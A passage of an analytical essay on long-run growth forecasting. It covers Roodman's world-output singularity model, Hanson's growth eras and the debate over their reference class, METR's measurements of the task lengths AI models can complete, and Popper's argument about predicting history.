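The mechanism also shows where acceleration could stop, because it needs better technology to lead to more people. After about 1960, better technology increasingly led to smaller families instead. Economists such as Oded Galor argue that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. In Kremer's fuller model, incomes rise if population takes time to catch up with technology, and sufficiently rich people choose to have fewer children. Von Foerster's coalition argument gave no reason to expect this, since it implied that a richer and better-connected population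 should have kept growing faster.

### A singularity in world output

Output can still accelerate when births fall, because a richer world can pay for more research per person. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) studied gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

In his model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, but random shocks constantly push output up or down. The shocks have lasting effects, since a plague that delays one invention also delays whatever people would have built on it. He estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, so each doubling tends to take about 68% as long as the one before.

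Roodman then simulated thousands of possible futures starting from 2019. In the median one, output becomes infinite in 2047. The probability that it never does is about one in 10⁶⁹, but that figure assumes the equation is right. It doesn't account for the chance that something outside the model disrupts growth.

There is good reason to doubt the equation. In an essay about the same work, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman refitted the model to the data before each date and checked how well it predicted the figure for that date. Output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low at every date since 1990. Without the random shocks, a curve with his exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of more than 6% a year in 2019. World output actually grew by about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, doubling over that period.

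The predicted date also depends on the data used. When Roodman fitted his model to data ending in 2000, the median singularity came in 2031, and adding 19 more years of data postponed it by 16 years. The same model gives 2175 when fitted to population. When it is fitted to output per person, the median path reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

Roodman estimated the size of the economy in 10,000 BCE by multiplying a guess of four million people by $400 each, an estimate of what a person needs to stay alive. His source for uncertainty gives an error in population of 100% for that date and 75% for the year 1. Historians' estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because historians often adapted one another's figures.

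For most dates before 1500, he also had to assume that income per person rose and fell with population, so his series shows average income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer. The model describes how growth depends on size, but some of its data came from an assumption about size.

Errors in the ancient figures affect the date less than one might expect. The median moved only to 2050 when Roodman shrank the early figures by amounts that reflected their uncertainty, and only to 2043 when he enlarged them instead. These errors matter more for deciding whether history follows one smooth curve or, as the economist Robin Hanson proposed, a series of separate growth eras.

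### After the singularity

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread, energy is limited, and people change their behaviour when circumstances change. He thinks the result points to an unstable future in which output might collapse or might grow enormously, most plausibly through AI.

In one of his simulations, he added natural resources that the economy uses up as it grows. Output accelerated much as before until the resources ran out, then fell almost to zero. Someone who saw only the acceleration could have fitted a curve with a singularity to it, but the curve would have given no warning of the crash.

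Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who say that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This is right in the limited sense that no real quantity can follow such a formula all the way to its singularity, so the singularity marks the latest date by which growth must depart from the formula. Exponential growth must also end eventually on a finite planet, but its formula gives no latest date. The departure can also come much earlier. Population growth fell behind the 1960 formula about half a century before its singularity, because of decisions about family size rather than a lack of room.

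Forecasters still disagree about what will replace the curve. Yakovenko changed the formula so that the population stays finite, and got a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. The United Nations projects slightly more people than that by 2026, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are a little lower. UN demographers, who work from births and deaths, expect the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

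## Hanson's projection of a new growth era from past ones

The economist Robin Hanson divides the history of growth into long eras, each with its own steady growth rate, rather than fitting one accelerating curve to it. Each change of era made growth more than a hundred times faster. He calculates that if another change of that size happened to the industrial economy, world output would double about every two weeks.

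### Foraging, farming and industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson used 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated early output from population by assuming that populations grew faster when income per person was higher. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson added only two population figures: about 10,000 people in two million BC, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

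| Era | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Times faster than the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 |

The first row gives the size of the largest animal brains instead of output. Hanson included it as a possible earlier era, but he didn't think it was directly comparable with the others.

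The date for industry looks like a misprint, but it follows from how the model lets eras overlap. Let *F* be what output would be if the old way of growing had carried on alone, and *I* what the new way would give alone. Hanson combines them as

output = (*F*ᵃ + *I*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is large, output is close to the larger of the two, so the economy switches almost at once. If *a* is close to zero, growth speeds up over centuries. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson finds this plausible because farmers competed with hunters for land and labour. Farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming.

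In the model, growth reaches about half its eventual speed when *F* and *I* are equal, which happens in 2020. Hal Finney, a computer scientist, doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson (2000) replied in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that output had been doubling only every 15 years because the world was still in the middle of the transition.

### From past speed-ups to the next one

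Dividing 6.3 years by 246, the larger of the two economic speed-ups, gives a doubling time of nine days. Dividing by the smaller, 144, gives 16 days, and dividing by the speed-up from brains to foraging gives 15 days. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate".

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, starts from the observed doubling time of 15 years, which makes growth under industry only about 60 times as fast as under farming. It concludes that the economy's doubling time would soon fall to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of three weeks to three months, so the article's range fits the 6.3-year figure better.

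Hanson uses the past changes between growth curves as his reference class, and assumes that the next speed-up will come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Someone extrapolating in the usual way would extend the curve of industrial growth, and expect output to keep doubling every 15 years, or every 6.3 years once the transition finished. Butler had also argued from past changes of state, such as birth and hatching, but he couldn't measure them, so he had no way to calculate what the next one would be like.

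Hanson also worked out how such a change might look if it began in 2041. Growth would be less than 0.4% faster than usual in 2040 and 6% faster in 2041 (for example, about 4.2% instead of 4%). By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

### How much two speed-ups can support

Even if Hanson is right that the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the past ones, it has a one in three chance of falling between the first two in size, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. Counting brains as a third past case raises the chance of falling within the past range to one in two. The close agreement between his figures therefore makes the forecast look more precise than it is.

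The agreement also depends on how Hanson combined the eras. When he added exponential curves together, he needed four, because the Industrial Revolution split into two smaller speed-ups, with doubling times of 58 years from 1730 and 15 years from 1903. This model's average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the model with three eras. Repeating past speed-ups gives a next doubling time of about three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a range of one month to four years, while in the abstract of a later version (Hanson 2000), Hanson wrote that the history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

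Hanson preferred three eras because the 58-year curve seemed only to make the transition slower. This is sensible, but it means he needed judgement as well as data to decide what counts as an era. He says that fire, writing and computers don't qualify because they left the basic growth rate unchanged. The data can't confirm this for fire, because they include only two figures for nearly two million years, and a fivefold speed-up between them could easily go unnoticed.

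Errors in those early figures matter less than the choice of model. If there had been 100,000 people in two million BC instead of 10,000, the foraging era's doubling time would be about 374,000 years, and the shortest forecast would fall from nine days to about six.

Hanson tested his preferred model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. This fit gave a doubling time of 6.4 years for industry, almost the same as before, but predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, when output actually grew 37-fold. It put the halfway point of the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model's estimates of timing were less reliable than its estimates of growth rates.

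Growth since he wrote provides another test, and this time the model's prediction was too high. With the parameters in the table, the model predicts that world output would grow by about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, but it actually grew by 3.7%. Some of the gap may come from measurement, because De Long's series includes the benefits of new kinds of goods, so it rises faster than ordinary output figures. Even so, growth shows no clear sign of approaching the 11.6% a year that a 6.3-year doubling time requires.

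The model is also little help in dating the next change. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next era should have begun in 1996 or 1976. Assuming 16 doublings, as for brain size, gives 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expected the change "within a century or so", and a commenter objected that most of his readers would die before anyone could check this.

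The pattern of ever-faster eras also has to end soon. An economy that doubled every two weeks would complete 16 doublings in about seven months, and another speed-up of 150 times would then make it double every couple of hours. Hanson accepts that even an economy that doubled every two years would reach physical limits within a few decades. So the speed-ups must stop after one or two more at most, and we can't tell from the eras so far whether they have already stopped.

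### What a forecaster could have inferred in 1700

Suppose someone in 1700 had known the first three rows of the table. If they had extended the farming curve, they would have expected output to go on doubling every 900 years. If they had used Hanson's method, they would have divided 909 years by 246, the speed-up from foraging to farming, and predicted an era with a doubling time of 3.7 years. The speed-up from brains to foraging would have given 6.0 years instead. Output eventually came to double about every 15 years, so the prediction from Hanson's method would have been too short by a factor of 2.5 to 4, and the one from the farming curve too long by a factor of 60.

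The forecaster would have done much worse on the date. Foraging lasted for 8.9 doublings, and a farming economy would take about 8,100 years to double that many times, so the forecast would have put the start of the new era around AD 3200. Nothing about the start of farming would have suggested coal or steam engines either.

Nobody in 1700 had the figures. Half a century earlier, Archbishop James Ussher had dated the creation of the world to 4004 BC, which is after farming becomes dominant in Hanson's table. Hanson also chose his method knowing how the Industrial Revolution had turned out, so this should not count as a successful prediction.

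Some people find it too fantastic that the economy could double every two weeks. Hanson replies that similar predictions before the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic. A landowner in 1700 would have found a doubling time of four years absurd. We therefore shouldn't reject a forecast just because it sounds absurd, though the 1960 forecast of infinite population also sounded absurd and turned out to be wrong.

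A forecaster in England might have learned more from England's own growth than from Hanson's eras. *Phase transitions and AGI*, an online discussion of those eras, includes estimates that British output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781. At that rate, output doubled every 116 years, almost eight times as fast as in Hanson's farming era, and much of this growth came before the factories. A participant who had defended sharply separate eras conceded that these figures supported a smoother acceleration.

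Hanson looks to archaeology for evidence about the start of farming. His model implies a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, whereas some archaeologists had described a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. He points to stone-tipped spears much older than expected, and to a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with many features of later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't measure growth, and gradual change would also fit a single accelerating curve.

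### Eras without a cause

Hanson's calculation uses only doubling times, so its result doesn't depend on what caused the speed-ups. In *Non-causal models*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong objects to this by imagining different histories. If more plants and animals had been easy to domesticate, people might have started farming earlier and grown richer faster. Hanson's method would then give a different forecast, although building intelligent machines would be no easier. And if human brains had been much simpler to scan and copy, engineers might have copied them decades ago, without any sign of it in the earlier growth figures.

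A forecast can sometimes ignore causes if it draws on many cases. An insurer with thousands of houses on its books can predict the number of fires in a city without looking at anyone's wiring. Armstrong finds Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer performance, more convincing than Hanson's projection because he finds it hard to imagine a small change that would have broken it. One of his commenters suggests that Moore's law seems sturdier only because it has about 25 cases behind it, while Hanson has four. Another points out that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, which suggests that its timing was less accidental than Armstrong supposes.

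Hanson also suggests causes, separately from his calculations. A new way of growing might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, which would explain why nobody industrialised in 5000 BC. He thinks the most likely cause of the next era is machines that can do most human mental work, and he guesses they will be software copies of human brains. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so replacing human labour would affect almost everything. People could also build these machines much faster than they can raise and educate children.

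This mechanism supports a large speed-up, but not clearly a 150-fold one. A comment on Hanson's blog quotes his earlier economic model of machine intelligence, in which growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year and output doubles every 18 months, more than 30 times as long as two weeks. Hanson says such models can also give much shorter doubling times, so the two approaches needn't conflict, but the two-week figure comes from the past speed-ups alone.

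### Electricity or the start of farming

Many economists would instead compare AI with electricity and computers. These are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy can use them. We have much better data about them than about the start of farming. The best evidence for this comparison is in Hanson's own article, where he notes that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 and that no particular technology had much visible effect on the figures. Someone who puts AI in this class will expect it to change many jobs while the economy grows at about its usual rate.

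The best reply is that electricity and computers needed people to work alongside them, so the supply of people still limited output. AI that could do nearly all the work would remove that limit. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute well enough for workers, because machines produce output that pays for more machines.

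The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that these results depend on a knife-edge assumption. If doubling the machines slightly less than doubles output, returns diminish and growth eventually slows. But the slowdown can take a long time. Suppose that doubling the machines raises output by 87%, that people reinvest a fixed share of output, and that machines never wear out. The growth rate of the stock of machines then falls by about 7% with each doubling, so it takes ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, to halve it. The paper's point is therefore a good objection to infinite growth but a much weaker one to a few decades of very fast growth.

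The choice of reference class therefore depends on whether AI will be able to do nearly all the work, which is a large part of what the forecaster wanted to find out. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls a dispute over which class to use "reference class tennis". Hanson compares AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky says he could just as well compare self-improving AI with the origin of life, and someone else could compare belief in it with failed prophecies of a new world. He would rather reason from causes, even if the predictions are vague.

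Yudkowsky accepts forecasts from reference classes when there are many similar cases. For example, students who expect to finish an essay ten days early usually finish about one day early, and we can predict this well because many similar students have written many similar essays. He thinks the start of farming is far too unlike self-improving AI, and such events are too rare, to support a forecast in the same way.

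Hanson replied that he had never based his whole case on the growth eras and had discussed Yudkowsky's causal arguments at length. He thinks that any forecast has to use general concepts, and that "intelligence" and "self-improvement" need a record of successful use as much as "growth era" does. This is a fair reply, because a causal argument built on untested concepts can be as unreliable as a comparison with two past cases.

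In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky sees no strong reason why the eras should follow a regular pattern, though he finds Hanson's projection reasonable as a best guess. He mainly uses the eras to answer people who say that transformative AI would break a long history of constant growth. He only needs to show that growth rates have changed enormously before, and the difference between farming and industry is enough to show that.

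### Continuity and rupture

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society are largely disagreeing about history. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to have a profound effect, with "skeptics", who don't. The two sides differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone should try to predict, and what path technology follows in the long run.

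Some transformationalists think the change is inevitable, a claim that Fisher and Severini say needs strong arguments. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology levels off, but argues that new ones arrive fast enough to keep overall progress exponential. Like Hanson, he sees a regular pattern across successive growth curves. The historian Henry Adams tried something similar in the 1900s. He started from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that the pace of progress would go "to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

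Fisher and Severini are convincing about claims of inevitability, since no study of current AI systems could show that a historical law will hold forever. They are less convincing if they mean that technical evidence can't settle much. Whether AI systems can do a lawyer's or an engineer's whole job is mostly a technical question, and the answer affects which parts of history are relevant.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues for continuity. He writes that history contains no true singularities, only rapid changes that people eventually brought under control with new laws and institutions. His examples include printing, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Hanson calls the Industrial Revolution a singularity, but this doesn't really contradict Makrehchi, because Hanson uses the word for a jump in the growth rate and Makrehchi for a change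 that escapes all control.

Makrehchi also cites the exchange of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. Like Butler, he is looking mainly at the survivors. European states and markets did absorb the exchange, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it, and most of the people of the Americas died.

Makrehchi doesn't rule out a rupture, and he suggests ways to notice one. Forecasters could check whether simple trends still predict AI performance, whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and whether schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years. These signs are useful but might not give much warning, because in Hanson's imagined transition the growth figures look almost normal a year before the change begins.

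A critic in a 2026 exchange complained that people who claim "AI is different" from every earlier technology can dismiss any comparison they don't like. When told that past technologies spread slowly, they answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around whatever slowed the others. The critic added that historians still disagree about how much the internet contributed to growth, even with full records, so we should be skeptical of confident arguments about a system nobody has built.

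The other side agreed that past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread, but not to whether it will automate all mental work. Electricity and television didn't, but nobody had a clear account of how they could, and the mechanism is much easier to see with AI. That is a good reason to treat AI differently on this one question. Someone who holds this view could also answer the critic's complaint by saying in advance what would change their mind. For example, they could agree to class AI with electricity if AI systems were able to do most office work for ten years while the world economy still grew at 3% or 4% a year.

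## The length of tasks AI can complete

Hanson had two or three past speed-ups from which to predict the next one. AI forecasters have more data, because the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has measured more than 30 AI models released since 2019. It rates each model by the length of the tasks the model can complete, based on how long they take a person. If this length keeps doubling at the same rate, AI models will soon be able to complete tasks that take a person months.

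### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, on tasks that mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations as the human time. An AI model then tries each task six times, using software tools, and a program scores the results.

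Models fail more often at tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes on the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time.

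If *b* is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. For an 80% chance, the task can be at most half an hour long. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed a similar gap between its 50% and 80% horizons when METR first measured it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, gives them as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes.

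A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also counts only tasks that nobody could easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

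In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured several models again. The first six rows of the table come from that work, and the last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a METR employee.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
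| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a step in curve fitting that limits extreme estimates. Every row except the last predates that correction.

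The intervals widen because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to measure how capable it is, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. In May, METR added an early version of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

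METR has since added harder tasks. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the original ones and some that call for judgement. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

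### From 12 hours to a working month

Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) puts a month of work at about 167 hours. Reaching that from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon requires a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which models it includes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date reached |
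|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 25 months | Early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |

All three rates predate the March correction. They use the same method, so the choice of window determines whether they put month-long tasks at the start of 2027 or more than a year later. The past data are consistent with laboratories having found a lasting way to improve their models faster, which would justify the shortest window, or having had a one-off boost, which would justify the longest.

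The starting point is also uncertain, since the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon of 66 hours would grow to a working month in about four months at the fastest rate, while one of 5.3 hours would take 32 months at the slowest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that we should trust the doubling times more than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even where few people attempted it or nobody succeeded. Allowing for this uncertainty in various ways changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error wouldn't change the doubling time, because it would multiply all the horizons by the same number, though it could shift the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by 1.2 doublings, or between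 three and a half and eight months at METR's rates. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which only METR has the data to check.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although many of the tasks were the same. GPT-4's estimated horizon dropped by a third or more and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

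Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined the 228 tasks and found that those taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Extending the horizon tenfold from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it tenfold again to five hours. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4o may come from models passing through this easier range, but not all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, and the horizon still rose from 60 minutes to 214 in the 164 days between that model and GPT-5, doubling about every 89 days.

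### Three curves through the same points

These calculations assume a fixed doubling time. Other forecasters have used curves that level off, or curves on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows invented examples of all three curves, in hours, each starting at 12 hours today. The exponential doubles every four months. On the faster curve, the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve levels off at 48 hours.

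| Time | S-curve | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 months ago | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Today | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| In 12 months | 37 | 96 | 125 |
| In 24 months | 47 | 768 | about 5,000 |

A year ago the curves differed by a factor of 1.4 at most, well within the error of METR's measurements. In two years they differ by a factor of about 100, and the fastest one reaches infinity after 40 months. Past data do little to distinguish such curves because the curves all have to fit the data roughly, however much they diverge afterwards.

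METR models the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete as exponential. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the kind of curve in the 1960 population formula. METR rejected the S-curve because it had seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate, but there may still be a ceiling.

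Later models have matched or exceeded the exponential trend. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, she thought that forecast was much too low. But one noisy measurement is weak evidence of acceleration. At METR's longest doubling time, Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours would have grown to about seven by the time Opus 4.6 came out, which is within Opus 4.6's confidence interval. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

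Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits the data about as well as exponential growth does. They first fitted a single S-curve to METR's horizons and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of a little under two hours on the figures they used, so this curve levels off below four hours. Their paper is dated 9 February 2026, and eleven days later METR published an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's new tasks had raised some horizons, GPT-5's by 55%, but dividing the Opus 4.6 estimate by 1.55 to adjust for this still leaves nearly eight hours, well above the curve's ceiling.

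Ge and colleagues' main proposal splits a model's ability into what it can do without reasoning and the boost it gets from training to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. They model each part as an S-curve and multiply the two. If several such technologies arrive one after another, each can take over as the previous one levels off, and the product of their curves can look exponential until the last one levels off. Kurzweil has a similar view of technology, but he expects new S-curves to keep arriving. Ge and colleagues put the steepest point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, and they expect a plateau unless there is another breakthrough.

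Ge and colleagues report that S-curves fit METR's horizons more closely than exponentials do, but their comparison is weak evidence for S-curves. They measured errors in minutes, so a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-5, although ten minutes is about three times GPT-4's whole horizon. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which makes proportional errors count equally. Ge and colleagues also scored an exponential version of their two-part model, and it did much worse than METR's simple exponential. The two-part version is flexible enough to match METR's curve almost exactly, so it must have done worse because they fitted it to whether models solved each task, not to the horizons. They acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fair, and say that data alone can't rule out either kind of growth.

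Ge and colleagues' two-part curve stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so only a few months of data can distinguish the two curves so far. The continued growth that Newsroom America reports for November counts somewhat against an early plateau. It doesn't refute the model, because Ge and colleagues could say that another breakthrough has started a third S-curve. A proper test would require defining in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

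The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a faster-than-exponential curve in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. A commenter on tdo's post read one of the scenario's lines as giving an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and took GPT-5's 25 minutes in August as strong evidence against it. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's 80% horizon reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the line was only a few months early. The line did worse later, since Naam says it implied tasks that take months by November 2026, while his own comparison of benchmark estimates with company data implies an 80% horizon of only about nine hours.

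This counts heavily against that particular curve, but not against acceleration in general. A curve whose doublings shorten by 3% each time instead of 10% would be very hard to tell from an exponential over the same period. Zvi reports in his commentary *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) that AI Futures' latest revision moved its forecasts towards earlier dates.

Naam also thinks all of these curves are misleading because METR's tasks are too tidy. He calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and he finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the curves predict. These tasks are much shorter than the curves suggest, and that difference is probably real, but it is less clear that growth is slower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed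 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, although at a much lower success rate than Naam's 80%.

### Tasks that nobody can time

Human working time is an easy unit to understand, but it depends on the person. METR's times are for someone new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. Few of the tasks have a penalty for mistakes, for example, and none involves working with or against anyone else.

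Better sampling could fix some of this, but it couldn't help with a task that no person can do, because such a task has no human time to measure. Similarly, if we rated vehicles by how long the same journey would take on foot, the ratings would work well enough for bicycles and trains, but a rocket to the moon would have no rating, since nobody can walk there. METR's scale can include a proof that one mathematician could find in 300 years, but not a proof that no mathematician could ever find.

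Forecasts soon reach task lengths that would be hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one index, converted it to time horizons, and extrapolated to a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula suggests that these are weeks of 168 hours rather than 40. If so, the central forecast is for tasks that would take one person more than a working year, and timing enough people on them would be slow and very expensive.

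A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach 80,000 hours between 2029 and 2032, depending on which of METR's three doubling times is used. No one person could finish a longer task in a career. METR could estimate how long a team would take, but it doesn't count a thousand short problems as one long task, which excludes work that a team can divide among its members.

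In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection. No measure of AI ability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, so whether progress looks exponential depends on the measure. This is right, and Fithian's easy stretch is a good example. A forecast about the horizon can still be useful if we care about the tasks themselves. For example, an employer doesn't need a universal scale to forecast when AI will be able to do a particular two-day job. But we can't use how long tasks take humans to forecast how AI abilities will grow after they exceed human ones.

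For METR's tasks that call for judgement, people judge the result instead of timing the work. People can often recognise a good evaluation without being able to design one, so these tasks can extend the measurements somewhat beyond what people can do themselves, but only as far as people can tell better work from worse.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that a large class of historical predictions was impossible, however good the measurements. His argument appears in full in vmasrani's blog post *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, which attacks the view that people should give priority to the far future.

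Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that we can't predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that we can't predict the future course of history. He says it follows that no theory of history could predict events as theoretical physics does, and that people who look for one have the wrong aim.

The first premise is hard to deny, and AI illustrates it, since someone had to discover how to train models to reason. Popper calls the second premise decisive. His reason is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could write out next year's discovery today would already have made it. He also offered a formal proof, using a technique he credited to the mathematician Alan Turing.

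This reasoning is convincing about the content of discoveries, but it doesn't extend to their rate. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what anyone will invent. Similarly, someone could forecast when AI models will complete week-long tasks without knowing which training methods will make that possible. If the second premise covers only content, the argument shows only that we can't predict the parts of history that depend on what people discover. We may still be able to predict some parts that depend on how much they discover.

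Popper also limited his argument by allowing predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. He could therefore accept that if the horizon doubles every 131 days, it will reach a working month in June 2027. He would object to dropping the condition, which turns the projection into a forecast.

Max Daniel, a researcher, pointed out that people already use trends this way, for example when they calculate what computing power will cost if Moore's law continues. He thought predicting advanced AI was harder than predicting the climate but the same kind of problem. vmasrani replied that climate forecasts rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while trends stop. This is a good reason to be less confident in a trend, but a forecast doesn't need a guarantee. A shopkeeper who orders ice cream for July relies on customers' habits, which no law of nature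 prevents from changing.

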